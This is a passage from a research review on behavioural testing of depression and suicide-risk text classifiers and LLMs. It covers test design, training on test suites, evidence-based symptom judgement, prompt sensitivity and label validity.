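In *Checking HateCheck*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) examined whether training on some tests improves a model's results on others. They took BERT models trained on hateful and harmless tweets and trained them further on half the cases in HateCheck, the suite of 29 tests for hate speech detectors. As expected, the models then did much better on new cases from the same tests.

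When the researchers left one test out of training, accuracy on that test still improved. Accuracy on a protected group's cases also improved when they left those cases out. But when they left out a whole class of related tests, such as everything about negation, accuracy fell slightly, though not significantly. On ordinary tweets, macro-F1 fell significantly.

Adding test sentences to the training data can introduce a new shortcut cue. One harmless tweet asked for a scholarship, with a space between every letter. After the model was trained on HateCheck, which contains spaced-out text only in hateful cases, its output for the tweet's correct label dropped from 98.46% to 1.39%.

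*Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2023) extended the study to CheckList's own suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension. The table gives results for standard fine-tuning, in per cent. The ordinary score is accuracy for sentiment and duplicate questions, and the share of exactly correct answers for reading comprehension. Each of the other columns is the harmonic mean of this score and the average pass rate, so a model must do well on both to get a high value.

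| Task | Training | Ordinary score | Tests seen in training | Test left out | Class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | ordinary data | 91.7 | none seen | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| Sentiment | then tests | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment | then both mixed | 90.8 | 93.9 | 90.0 | 80.4 |
| Duplicate questions | ordinary data | 91.3 | none seen | 74.7 | 74.7 |
| Duplicate questions | then tests | 89.4 | 93.3 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
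| Duplicate questions | then both mixed | 91.8 | 94.3 | 79.2 | 75.9 |
| Reading comprehension | ordinary data | 84.6 | none seen | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Reading comprehension | then tests | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Reading comprehension | then both mixed | 83.4 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 63.5 |

Training on tests clearly helped with sentiment analysis, even on classes of test the model had not trained on. On the other tasks, most of the gain disappeared for such classes. Mixing ordinary data into the training prevented the worst drops in performance. Without it, the reading comprehension model answered only 3.8% of ordinary questions exactly right, down from 84.6%, while still passing nearly all the minimum functionality tests.

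The sentiment experiments also confirmed that a model can learn to satisfy invariance and directional tests by ceasing to perform the task. When a directional test requires that a score not fall, Luz de Araujo and Roth penalise a fall of size *d* by −ln(1 − *d*). The penalty is 0.36 for a fall of 0.3 and zero for no change. Their penalty for invariance tests is lowest when the model gives both versions the same label with complete certainty. A model that gives every text the same label with complete certainty therefore minimises both penalties.

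A model trained further on these two types alone came close to giving a constant answer on each set of sentences. It labelled 95.18% of ordinary film sentences negative, though 47.25% were, and 0.29% of the minimum functionality cases negative, though 43.42% were. DECK's retraining presumably used ordinary labels, so its RoBERTa would have reached a constant answer in a different way.

Training a model on one test can also make it worse at a similar test that needs the opposite label. Swapping the names in "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" doesn't change the answer, but swapping them in "Is Natalie lying to Sophia?" can. A model trained on only one of these patterns may give both the same label. Statements and denials of a symptom pose the same risk, because "I have problems with my appetite" and "I have no problems with my appetite" differ by one word.

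Luz de Araujo and Roth do not recommend training on behavioural tests with current methods, though some combinations of data and training method improved overall results.

### Building the questionnaire into the model

Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, gave the model information about symptoms in a different way. They restricted what it could use:

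1. They wrote search patterns for each PHQ-9 symptom, such as "can't sleep", and used them to collect example posts. To make counter-examples, they negated some of these posts and changed "I" to "she" in others.
2. They trained nine small classifiers on these posts, one per symptom.
3. They froze those classifiers and trained a second network to decide whether a user was depressed from the nine classifiers' outputs for each post.

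The second network never receives the words themselves, so it is less able to rely on cues such as a favourite topic. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with an unrestricted BERT model and with a version with one extra channel that could learn any signal. All three datasets come from Reddit but define depressed users and controls differently. In RSDD and eRisk, the depressed users had reported a diagnosis, while in TRT they belonged to a depression forum.

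| Trained on | Tested on | F1: symptoms | F1: extra channel | F1: BERT | AUC: symptoms | AUC: extra channel | AUC: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | eRisk | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| RSDD | TRT | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
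| eRisk | TRT | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The symptom model's F1 was significantly higher than BERT's in five of the six comparisons and tied with it in the other. These results are much more convincing than DECK's. Depressed users are a small minority in all three datasets, so always answering "depressed" would give an F1 of only about 0.14 to 0.22 if the test sets have the same proportion of depressed users as the full datasets. The symptom model beat that baseline every time, and its AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, shows that it ranks users well. BERT's F1 of 0.15 on eRisk is below the baseline even though its AUC is 0.84, so it ranked users well but its cut-off was badly placed.

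The extra channel lowered AUC in five of the six transfers, which supports the idea that the restriction itself helps. But the restriction lowers performance on familiar data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested on eRisk, the symptom model's F1 was 0.55, compared with 0.71 for BERT.

Counting matches to the search patterns, without a neural network, gave an average F1 of 0.39 across the six transfers, slightly above BERT's 0.36. Much of this difference may come from a better-placed cut-off, since a small network using the same matches had a lower average AUC than BERT (0.77 against 0.80).

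In a follow-up, *A Simple and Flexible Modeling for Mental Disorder Detection*, Song, Shin and colleagues (2023) found a much smaller advantage after retraining the symptom model on posts from Reddit's depression forum and random other forums. Its AUC on eRisk was 0.788, against 0.781 for BERT. On RSDD the AUCs were 0.515 and 0.508, so neither model was much better than guessing. The benefit of the restriction evidently depends on the training data.

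Song and colleagues' own model, which compares each text with written descriptions of symptoms, did slightly better, with AUCs of 0.795 and 0.520. They also tested the model with descriptions of the wrong disorder, a kind of control that DECK's experiment lacks. On depression posts from their own data, F1 was 89.6% with the right descriptions and between 88.2% and 88.5% with the wrong ones, about the same as plain RoBERTa's 88.6%. The bipolar descriptions gave the lowest score even though they include all nine depressive symptoms, so the content of the descriptions cannot fully explain the results.

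### More varied symptom sentences

DECK's directional tests contain 37 sentences, very little material for learning how people describe nine symptoms. In *SynSym*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 18,254 examples. GPT-4o first divided each of 14 depressive symptoms into about 18 narrower ideas, then wrote about each idea in clinical and everyday language. They trained MentalBERT on these examples to recognise which symptoms a post mentions, which is a different task from labelling the post as depressed.

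The model trained only on the synthetic sentences had a macro-F1 of 0.778 on PsySym (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a collection of Reddit posts with symptom labels. Training on PsySym's own data gave 0.811, while training on two other real collections gave only 0.412 and 0.440. A model can therefore apply what it learns from varied synthetic sentences to real posts.

The result on D2S, a collection of tweets, is weaker evidence because the task was easier than the one a model would face in use. Kang and colleagues had left figurative language out of the synthetic data, and for this test they used a language model to rewrite the tweets in plainer, more clinical terms. Training on real and synthetic data together raised scores over real data alone by 0.019 on PsySym, 0.007 on a second Reddit collection and 0.011 on D2S. The last two gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

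### Tests to keep out of training

If a test sentence was in the training data, passing the test may show only that the model remembers the sentence. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes the wider problem, in which developers improve a chosen measure at the expense of the task or of other requirements. Of the 74 papers reviewed, 62 tried to improve such a measure, but only 48 checked the effect on other measures.

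Holding back a random selection of cases is not enough, because a sentence such as "I have insomnia" can follow one tweet in training and another in the test. The model would then be tested on a symptom sentence it was trained on. A new wording of the same symptom is a harder test, and a symptom missing from the training data is harder still.

For DECK, a tester could train on sentences that state or deny eight of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, then test on the sentences for the ninth. Leaving out each symptom in turn would take nine runs. Each run needs a matching run with neutral sentences, and both need several seeds. The tester should also report specificity and recall on unedited texts from outside sources, so that a model that merely predicts "depressed" more often is not mistaken for a better one.

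The tester also needs a final set of tests that nobody consults during development. Developers who repeatedly choose the version that passes the most tests will gradually fit the model to those tests, even if the test sentences never enter the training data.

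## Testing large language models with edited symptom statements

DECK's directional tests add a sentence such as "I have insomnia" to the end of a tweet. That edit is too imprecise for an interview, where a person may mention sleep several times and talk about other people or earlier periods of their life. In October 2026, Xu, Zhu and colleagues published *EVIDIAL*, which uses more precise edits to test whether large language models can judge what an interview shows about a symptom. The models did far worse than people, although missing answers make their exact scores unreliable.

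An added sentence also concerns only one symptom. A single PHQ-8 item adds at most 3 points to the score, and the screening threshold is 10, so even a clear statement of insomnia often shouldn't change the label of a whole interview. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about one symptom at a time. Their main data are 2,744 participant-symptom pairs, drawn from 271 English interviews in E-DAIC and interviews with 72 Chinese psychiatric patients.

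### Four checks on a symptom statement

In EviDial, a statement counts as evidence only if it passes four checks. It must concern the participant, fall within the period that the questionnaire covers, and cover the symptom in question. The participant must also not take it back later. Xu and colleagues illustrate the checks with four remarks about sleep:

| Remark | Result |
|---|---|
| "My mother can't sleep at all" | Does not count, because it concerns another person |
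| "I had terrible insomnia in college" | Does not count, because it is too long ago |
| "I haven't been sleeping well this week" | Counts as evidence of a sleep problem |
| "Well, actually I meant last month" | Cancels the previous remark |

The participant has mentioned poor sleep three times, but no usable evidence remains at the end. A program that counted words about insomnia would wrongly treat these mentions as evidence.

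The check on coverage is stricter for denials, because one part of a symptom is enough to show that it is present, but a denial has to rule out every part. The PHQ item on sleep includes sleeping too much, so "I fall asleep easily" doesn't rule out a sleep problem. By this standard, some of DECK's denials are incomplete. For example, "I never think about hurting myself" doesn't rule out thoughts about being dead, which the same item covers.

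After the checks remove the statements that don't count, the remaining evidence is in one of four states. Let *K* be the set of answers that fit this evidence, where 1 means the symptom is present and 0 means it is absent.

| State | Evidence left | *K* | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | none | not defined | "My brother sleeps badly" |
| Partial | some | {0, 1} | "I had one bad night" |
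| Conflicting | some | empty | "I can't sleep" and "I sleep perfectly well" |
| Sufficient | some | {1} or {0} | "I've slept badly for two weeks" |

In the sleep example, the state is absent after the first two remarks, sufficient after the third and absent again after the fourth. "Absent" refers only to the evidence, since the person may well have insomnia without having said so.

Models make the kind of error that the check on time is meant to catch. *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated* (2025) examined life-history interviews in which a language model had wrongly reported symptoms. Some of these errors involved past or improving problems, which suggests that the model sometimes treated old distress as current.

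### The eight classes of edit

Xu and colleagues turned the checks into eight classes of edit. The examples below are invented. Those for P3 and P8 start from an interview that contains no evidence about sleep, and the others start from a participant who has said "I've slept badly for two weeks".

| Class | Edit | Example | Expected state | Acts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | Delete the evidence | The sentence is gone | absent | directional |
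| P2 | Withdraw it later | "Sorry, ignore what I said about sleep" | absent | directional |
| P3 | Insert a denial | "I've slept normally every night for two weeks" | sufficient, no symptom | directional |
| P4 | Insert a distractor: another period | "I slept badly at school too" | sufficient, symptom | invariance |
| P4 | Insert a distractor: another person | "My brother sleeps badly too" | sufficient, symptom | invariance |
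| P4 | Insert a distractor: a weak denial | "It's not the end of the world" | sufficient, symptom | invariance |
| P4 | Insert a distractor: a withdrawn remark | "I nap all day. No, I don't, actually" | sufficient, symptom | invariance |
| P5 | Move the evidence outside the period | "I slept badly until last month" | absent | directional |
| P6 | Weaken the evidence | "I had one bad night" | partial | directional |
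| P7 | Insert a contradiction | "I sleep perfectly well" | conflicting | directional |
| P8 | Deny the symptom for part of the period | "I slept fine last night" | partial | directional |

Only P4 is an invariance test, because the original evidence remains and the answer should stay the same. The other seven classes are directional tests that require a particular answer. Unlike DECK's directional tests, they can therefore detect a model that always gives the same answer.

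The scoring is closer to that of a minimum functionality test, because Xu and colleagues compare the model's answer for the edited interview with the expected state, regardless of its answer before the edit. A model that answered "partial" both before and after a P4 edit would pass an ordinary invariance test but fail this one. A failure on P4 therefore doesn't prove that the distractor caused the error, since the model may have assessed the original evidence incorrectly too.

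Studies in general medicine have measured that effect. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), language models changed their diagnosis in 8.3% to 31.7% of cases after the researchers inserted repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text. *Sense and Sensitivity* kept only cases where the clinicians' majority verdict stayed the same after the edit, to exclude edits that changed the right answer. GPT-4o's accuracy on one triage question still fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the patient wrote in an uncertain tone.

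According to *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026), deleting a statement that a symptom is absent should not imply that the symptom is present. The study also replaced findings with a note that they were not specified, and checked whether its results still held. In an interview, deleting an answer but leaving the question could suggest that the participant refused to reply. Testing both deletion and replacement would show whether the model's output changes because of the missing evidence or because of the gap in the transcript.

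### How the models did as judges of evidence

Xu and colleagues gave the edited interviews to models from the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families and asked them to judge the state of the evidence. To pass, a model had to be right in at least 85% of cases, with a statistical lower bound of at least 75%. No model passed in either of two runs. The table gives the number of correct answers, and P8 is included in two of its rows.

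| What the edits test | Classes | Claude | Gemini | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom a statement concerns | P4 (another person) | 2 / 11 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 11 |
| Period | P4 (another period), P5, P8 | 12 / 64 | 16 / 64 | 0 / 64 |
| Coverage of the symptom | P3, P4 (weak denial) | 1 / 35 | 10 / 35 | 0 / 35 |
| Withdrawal | P2, P4 (withdrawn remark) | 4 / 36 | 6 / 36 | 0 / 36 |
| Combining the evidence | P1, P7 | 6 / 50 | 2 / 50 | 2 / 50 |
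| Choosing the right state | P6, P8 | 17 / 61 | 20 / 61 | 0 / 61 |

The best result is Gemini's 20 of 61, or 32.8%. Xu and colleagues report a range of 4% to 28% for individual models, but their table gives 0% to 32.8%. Human annotators, who did not know the intended states, recovered 80% to 92% of them across the six groups. The criterion is strict, since an annotator who scored 80% on a group would have failed it.

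There are five possible answers, because sufficient evidence can point either way, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Adding up the rows gives an accuracy of 21% for Gemini, 16% for Claude and under 1% for Qwen. Models that can follow an interview should do better, and missing answers probably explain much of the shortfall. The first run had mismatches between the instructions and the program that checked the answers, and errors at the companies supplying the models. Xu and colleagues fixed these faults but still got only 269 valid answers. Of the 246 interviews with any valid answer, 223 had one from only one model.

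The table nevertheless uses the same denominator for all three models, so it seems to count missing answers as failures. Xu and colleagues did not let a model judge edits written by a model of the same family, so some models may never have been asked about some interviews. Qwen's zeros are therefore weak evidence about its ability. If the table and the 269 valid answers come from the same run, at most 98 of those answers (36%) were right. That is far below the human result, so missing answers cannot explain the whole gap.

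The valid answers on denials suggest that the models fail in different ways. When a denial was the only evidence (P3), Gemini correctly answered "sufficient, no symptom" in 10 of 16 cases and Claude in none of 5. When the denial contradicted earlier evidence (P7), the correct answer was "conflicting", which Claude gave in only 1 of 13 cases. Gemini answered "sufficient, no symptom" in 10 of 12, as if the denial had cancelled the earlier evidence. These counts are too small to rank the models. A model that lets any denial override earlier evidence would do well on DECK's denial tests, which a model passes by lowering its depression score, whatever the text said before.

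Xu and colleagues tested the models as judges of evidence and did not ask any of them to predict depression, or even a single symptom, from an edited interview. A classifier might ignore a remark about somebody's mother and still be unable to name the state of the evidence. The same interviews could be used to test classifiers by asking whether the participant has the symptom, with "cannot tell" as an allowed answer. P4 edits should then leave a correct "yes" unchanged, and deletion should change it to "cannot tell".

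### Correct labels without sufficient evidence

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues used unedited interviews to measure how often the text supported a correct prediction. They tested three lightweight models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-Plus, on 87 participant-symptom pairs. A prediction was correct if it agreed with the participant's questionnaire or clinical rating, where any item score above zero meant that the symptom was present.

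When asked a direct question, each model got 52 of the 87 right, and all three got the same 42 right. The interview contained sufficient evidence for the correct answer in only 8 of those 42 cases. The evidence was absent or partial in 28 cases and supported the opposite answer in the other 6.

Xu and colleagues also tried three other ways of asking. Across all twelve combinations of model and method, between 69.2% and 96.9% of the correct answers lacked sufficient evidence. Requiring a quotation from the participant didn't help. Letting a model decline when it judged the context insufficient reduced the number of unsupported answers, but the models then answered only 34.5% to 67.8% of the questions, and at least 69.2% of their correct answers still lacked sufficient evidence.

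These figures reflect the interviews more than the models. In the full data, 82.8% of the pairs had absent or partial evidence, so a model whose correct answers were unrelated to the evidence would have support for fewer than one in five of them, which is roughly what the audit found. Evidence was sufficient for 74.1% of the pairs from the Chinese psychiatric interviews but only 1.9% of those from E-DAIC, which supplies 79% of all pairs. A language model had reformatted the E-DAIC transcripts, and nobody had independently checked whether this preserved their clinical meaning, so some evidence may have been lost before the test.

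The reference is also open to question. Xu and colleagues built it by combining judgments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3.8 Max and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and models from the same families had done badly on the edited interviews. The reference also contains no case where the evidence is sufficient to show that a symptom is absent, so a correct answer of "no sleep problem" after a clear denial could never be scored as supported.

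Two checks suggest the gap is nevertheless real. Among pairs where the questionnaire or rating recorded a symptom, 76.0% still lacked sufficient evidence, so denials cannot explain the whole gap. For the second check, two annotators labelled 120 pairs without seeing the models' judgments, and a third person settled disagreements. Their labels matched the reference in 76.5% of cases. When Xu and colleagues rescored the overlapping predictions with the human labels, the average unsupported share of correct answers fell from 81.8% to 79.1%.

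A mismatch can also come from the questionnaire. According to the reference, 100 pairs contained sufficient evidence of a symptom that the participant's score did not record. *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a search of 750 transcripts for such contradictions, such as a participant who scored zero for sleep problems but described them in conversation. A label may therefore be correct even when the evidence for it is missing, and a prediction may count as an error despite being well supported.

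### Silence and the wording of the question

How a model treats symptoms that a person neither reports nor denies also has a large effect on ratings of whole interviews. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each rated the same 189 interviews, and people with a predicted PHQ-8 score of 10 or more were flagged as screening positive. The median share of people flagged fell by 27 percentage points when the models were told to treat unmentioned symptoms as absent. Without that instruction, the models evidently inferred many symptoms that nobody had reported. Neither policy is obviously right, because the PHQ-8 records symptoms whether or not they come up in conversation.

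Lin also ran what was effectively an invariance test on the question instead of the interview. The models answered with one of four letters, from A for "not at all" to D for "nearly every day". Reversing the letters should change nothing, but it changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points, and by as much as 85. It changed 20% of individual decisions, compared with 7% when the model was asked to answer as a psychiatrist. The models ranked people better with numbered answers than with letters, with a median AUC of 0.78 against 0.71.

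A tester who edits symptom statements therefore has to keep the question and answer format fixed, and should repeat the test with at least one other format. Otherwise the result may depend on an arbitrary choice of letters. Lin's study used open models such as Mistral 7B. Larger models ranked people better, but even for the largest, the share of people flagged varied by tens of percentage points between set-ups.

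### Explicit and implicit suicidal language

DECK's statements of suicidal thoughts, on which one BERT model did very badly, are all direct, but many people express such thoughts indirectly. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a test set, DeepSuiMind, from 1,308 texts that hint at suicidal thoughts without stating them. A language model wrote the texts from psychological descriptions of negative thinking and situations such as unemployment or bereavement. Li and colleagues kept a text only if two annotators agreed that it contained suicidal ideation.

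Eight models replied to each text, and GPT-4 judged whether the reply was suitable. Despite its title, the study did not ask the models to identify anything. The share of suitable replies ranged from 35.8% for a Llama 3 model to 85.7% for Gemini 1.5. Li and colleagues conclude that most models struggle to detect implicit suicidal thoughts, but a model could recognise the risk and still write a poor reply. When they told the models beforehand that the person had been expressing existential concerns, the share of suitable replies fell for six of the eight. This suggests that the main problem was not a failure to notice distress, since the hint should then have helped.

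Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, measured how well models detect suicide risk. They trained BERT on Reddit posts, where posts from a suicide forum counted as suicidal and posts from a forum for teenagers counted as non-suicidal. Most of the suicidal posts were explicitly suicidal. They then tested BERT and two large language models on held-out Reddit posts and on 1,605 texts from DeepSuiMind. The last column below is calculated from the published recall and F1, given that the Reddit test set has equal numbers of suicidal and non-suicidal posts.

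| Model | Instruction | Recall, explicit | Recall, implicit | Non-suicidal Reddit posts labelled suicidal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none (fine-tuned) | 96.71% | 88.47% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | balanced | 84.76% | 51.71% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | cautious, if in doubt "suicidal" | 99.98% | 99.00% | 82% |
| GPT-4o mini | balanced | 90.47% | 93.95% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | cautious, if in doubt "suicidal" | 99.66% | 97.88% | 54% |
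| BERT, then a vote with language models | several | 98.71% | 99.94% | 4% |

GPT-5 had almost perfect recall, but it also labelled about four fifths of the ordinary teenage posts suicidal. DeepSuiMind cannot be used to measure such false positives, because every text in it is suicidal. For the same reason, the F1 scores of up to 99.97% that Song and colleagues report on this set give no information beyond recall.

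GPT-5's recall on implicit texts nearly doubled when the instruction changed, so the 51.71% figure doesn't measure a fixed ability. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, recognised 94% of the same texts with the balanced instruction. GPT-5 may simply have required stronger evidence before giving the label.

The difference between explicit and implicit recall is hard to interpret as well. The explicit texts are real posts, while the implicit ones are machine-written and on average two and a half times as long. Song and colleagues limited BERT to 256 tokens, but the implicit texts average 420, so the end of a typical one was cut off. Some of BERT's eight-point drop may come from this truncation rather than from implicit language. A fairer test would use three versions of the same situation, similar in length, with explicit suicidal thoughts, implied ones, and distress without suicidal thoughts.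 The third version would show whether a model detects suicidal meaning or labels all distress suicidal.

### Newer models

Later test sets do include distress and figurative language without suicidal meaning. For *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 messages from Singaporean and public sources, including harmless exaggerations about work. They again judged replies rather than detection. GPT 5.6 Terra's replies fully met the reference standard in 64.8% to 90.5% of cases, depending on which of three peer-support workers the standard was modelled on. They attribute part of this range to some standards having more requirements than others.

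Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, compared automated methods for sorting 516 posts from Reddit's suicide forum into four levels of severity, using one psychiatrist's labels as the reference. The best prompted language model had a macro-F1 of 0.562, and the best commercial moderation tool had 0.395. All the automated methods had most difficulty separating suicidal thoughts from behaviour such as considering a method. The psychiatrist also wrote the definitions and the models' instructions, which may favour the prompted models.

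*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of frontier systems and covers psychiatric emergencies in general. It tested models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 28 types of case at four levels of urgency. The set works somewhat like a directional test in which the severity changes and the type of problem stays the same. The chatbots rated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%) as less urgent than they were, each time by one level, but 97.1% of all their errors overstated the urgency. They correctly rated only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week.

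These chatbots recognised most emergencies but often failed to lower their rating when the case was milder. Each message contained every relevant fact, which makes the task easier than in a real conversation. Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) report in *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation* that the course of a conversation makes models worse at detecting suicidal thoughts relative to clinicians.

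None of these studies tests whether a frontier model discounts a symptom that belongs to someone else, is in the past or has been retracted. Xu and colleagues say that an evaluation of frontier models on held-out participants is under way. Until results appear, EviDial's low scores apply only to the models it tested, and current systems may score higher.

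## Writing valid and safe tests for mental-health text

A behavioural test is valid only if its expected answer is correct. In sentiment analysis, that answer is usually easy to justify. For example, "The food was awful" is negative whoever wrote it. The answer is harder to justify for depression, because depression is a condition of a person that lasts for weeks, and a single tweet or utterance seldom contains enough information to diagnose it. A tester who writes the wrong answer will mark correct models as faulty, and may pass a model that misses people who need help.

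### Text labels and person labels

A text label records what a passage says, such as whether its writer reports a symptom, so anyone can check it against the passage. A person label records whether the writer is depressed, which often can't be determined from the passage. TWSELFDIAG and DAIC-WOZ have person labels, which Novikova and Shkaruta copied to every tweet and utterance. Most of these tweets and utterances say nothing about depression, so the text doesn't justify a minimum functionality test (MFT) that requires a classifier to predict the copied label.

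Person labels can also be wrong. *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) cites studies in which self-reported past diagnoses of depression agreed only modestly with diagnostic interviews. *How Mental Health Self-Disclosure Becomes Visible* (2026) warns that a post such as "I was diagnosed with depression" records something a person did on social media, not a verified diagnosis.

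Adding a symptom sentence doesn't solve the problem, because reaching the PHQ-9 threshold of 10 takes at least four symptoms and posts rarely mention that many. In *ReDSM5* (2025), a collection of Reddit posts that an expert annotated for symptoms of depression, the average post expressed 1.39 symptoms, which would give about 4 points even at the highest frequency. The expert found no symptoms in 392 posts that an earlier annotation had flagged. "I have insomnia" therefore justifies labelling the text as mentioning a sleep problem, or expecting that the depression score should not fall, but not labelling the text "depressed".

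The PHQ-9 also covers only the two weeks before someone completes it. In *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*, Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) compared web use by 1,146 German adults with monthly PHQ-9 scores, and counted only activity from the two weeks before each questionnaire. The tweets in TWSELFDIAG aren't matched to a period of symptoms in this way, because they come from the month before someone mentioned a diagnosis that could be years old.

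Their results also linked symptoms to more time on some online activities and less on others. On phones, people with persistent symptoms spent more time on social media, messaging and entertainment. On desktop computers, people with more severe bodily symptoms, such as fatigue, spent less time on news and shopping. On either device, browsing habits accounted for only 3% to 10% of the variation in symptom scores. The study used browsing logs rather than text, but it suggests that a sentence such as "I was online all evening" has no single expected effect on a depression score.

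### A clinical check of symptom labels

Text labels are easier to justify, but only if the people who assign them understand the symptom. *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* (Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias, 2024) examined PRIMATE, a set of 2,003 posts from a Reddit forum for people seeking help with depression. Five crowd workers had marked which PHQ-9 questions each post answered. Sirts, a practising clinical psychology intern, reread 170 posts for one symptom, loss of interest or pleasure. The new labels separated posts that only mentioned the symptom from "answerable" posts, which gave clear evidence of it.

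Milintsevich (2024) reports in *Estimation of Depression Level from Text* that the crowd workers had found the symptom in 81 of the 170 posts. Sirts marked 38 posts as mentioning it and 12 as answerable. The published precision figures imply that at most 29 of the crowd workers' 81 posts met either standard, so at least 52 were false positives.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance, then:

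κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

The crowd workers' labels matched the "mentioned" labels in 55.9% of posts, but chance alone would give 51.3%, so kappa is only 0.09 for "mentioned", and it is 0.03 for "answerable". The crowd workers had agreed with one another much more, with a kappa of 0.67 that rose to 0.85 after mental-health professionals became involved, but people can also agree because they share a misunderstanding.

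The 170 posts probably contain more label errors than the rest of PRIMATE, because Milintsevich and colleagues picked posts on which a model had got at least one symptom wrong. They also had only one clinical annotator, so they couldn't measure how reliable the new labels were. Even so, a tester who turned the original labels into MFTs would penalise models for some correct answers. Few other collections have better labels. Milintsevich counts 20 accessible social-media datasets on depression, of which only three had any manual annotation and only one involved a clinician.

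### Figurative, quoted and outdated statements

People can use the same words to report a symptom, exaggerate, quote somebody or describe the past. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, used Llama-3-8B, a small and now old language model, to find posts in which people disclosed mental distress. Two people checked 250 of the posts. The rules for this check excluded quotations, jokes, metaphors, awareness campaigns and remarks about others. The model had marked 60.8% of the 250 posts as disclosures, and the reviewers marked 17.2%. A looser rule would have turned some of the model's 110 false alarms into correct answers, so a tester needs to write the rule down before writing any cases.

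The model made the opposite mistake on suicidal thoughts. It missed 29 of the 65 posts that the reviewers counted as suicidal and wrongly flagged only 2 of the other 211.

Nguyen and colleagues measured how misleading phrases affect training. They collected examples by searching for symptom phrases and filtered out likely false matches. When they put those matches back, the average F1 of their symptom classifiers fell by nearly 0.12. Posts with positive sentiment lowered F1 the most, followed by posts with third-person pronouns. *BanglishDepYT* (2026) lists empathy, reactions to sad songs and exaggerated frustration as likely causes of false alarms in Bengali comments.

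Statements about the past and about recovery cause similar trouble. *Before the Labels* (2026) found that 27.8% of the passages labelled as present suicidal thoughts in a set of clinical notes contained markers of the past. *The Topology of Recovery* (2026) searched Reddit users' later posts for phrases such as "I'm feeling better", and had three volunteers per user read sequences of posts and judge whether the person had improved. The phrases agreed only moderately with the volunteers' majority verdicts (kappa 0.52).

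Four invented texts show how much a tester can fix in advance:

| Text | What a test may fix |
|---|---|
| "The poster at the bus stop says 'Feeling hopeless? Talk to us.'" | A text label: the writer reports no symptom |
| "I'm so depressed, they've cancelled my favourite show" | A direction: the score should be lower than for "I'm so depressed, I can't even enjoy my favourite show" |
| "I could hardly get out of bed last winter. I'm doing much better now." | A direction: the score should be no higher than if the second sentence were "I'm no better now." |
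| "I'm fine. Please stop asking." | Nothing |

The writer of the poster text is clearly quoting but could still be depressed, so a tester can label the text but not the writer.

The remark about the cancelled show is probably an exaggeration. *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* (2017) gives a similar example about an exam, and the annotation guidelines in *Data set creation and empirical analysis for detecting signs of depression* (2022) place momentary feelings in the "not depressed" class. But this is not certain enough to give the remark a fixed label. Comparing it with the alternative version is safer, because that version describes a loss of pleasure.

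Someone who is doing much better may still have several symptoms, so the recovery text can be compared with another text but not labelled as depressed or not depressed. "I'm fine" could be sincere or a way of ending the conversation, so a tester can record how models respond to it but has no grounds for passing or failing them.

Even the expected direction of change in a classifier's prediction can be wrong when an added sentence contradicts the original text, as some of DECK's do. If "I feel rested and full of energy" follows a tweet about a third night without sleep, a clinician might suspect mania, in which people sleep little and feel energetic, and would want to know more.

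### HateCheck as a model

Röttger and colleagues took much more care over expected answers when they built HateCheck. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and identified 59 abilities they could test. They kept 29, leaving out humour because people disagreed about when a joke is hateful.

They then wrote 3,901 cases and had five trained annotators label each one. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.93. At least four of the five annotators agreed with the intended label in 3,879 cases (99.4%). To keep the number of cases equal across groups, Röttger and colleagues dropped the other 22 and every case from the same templates, 173 in total, which left 3,728.

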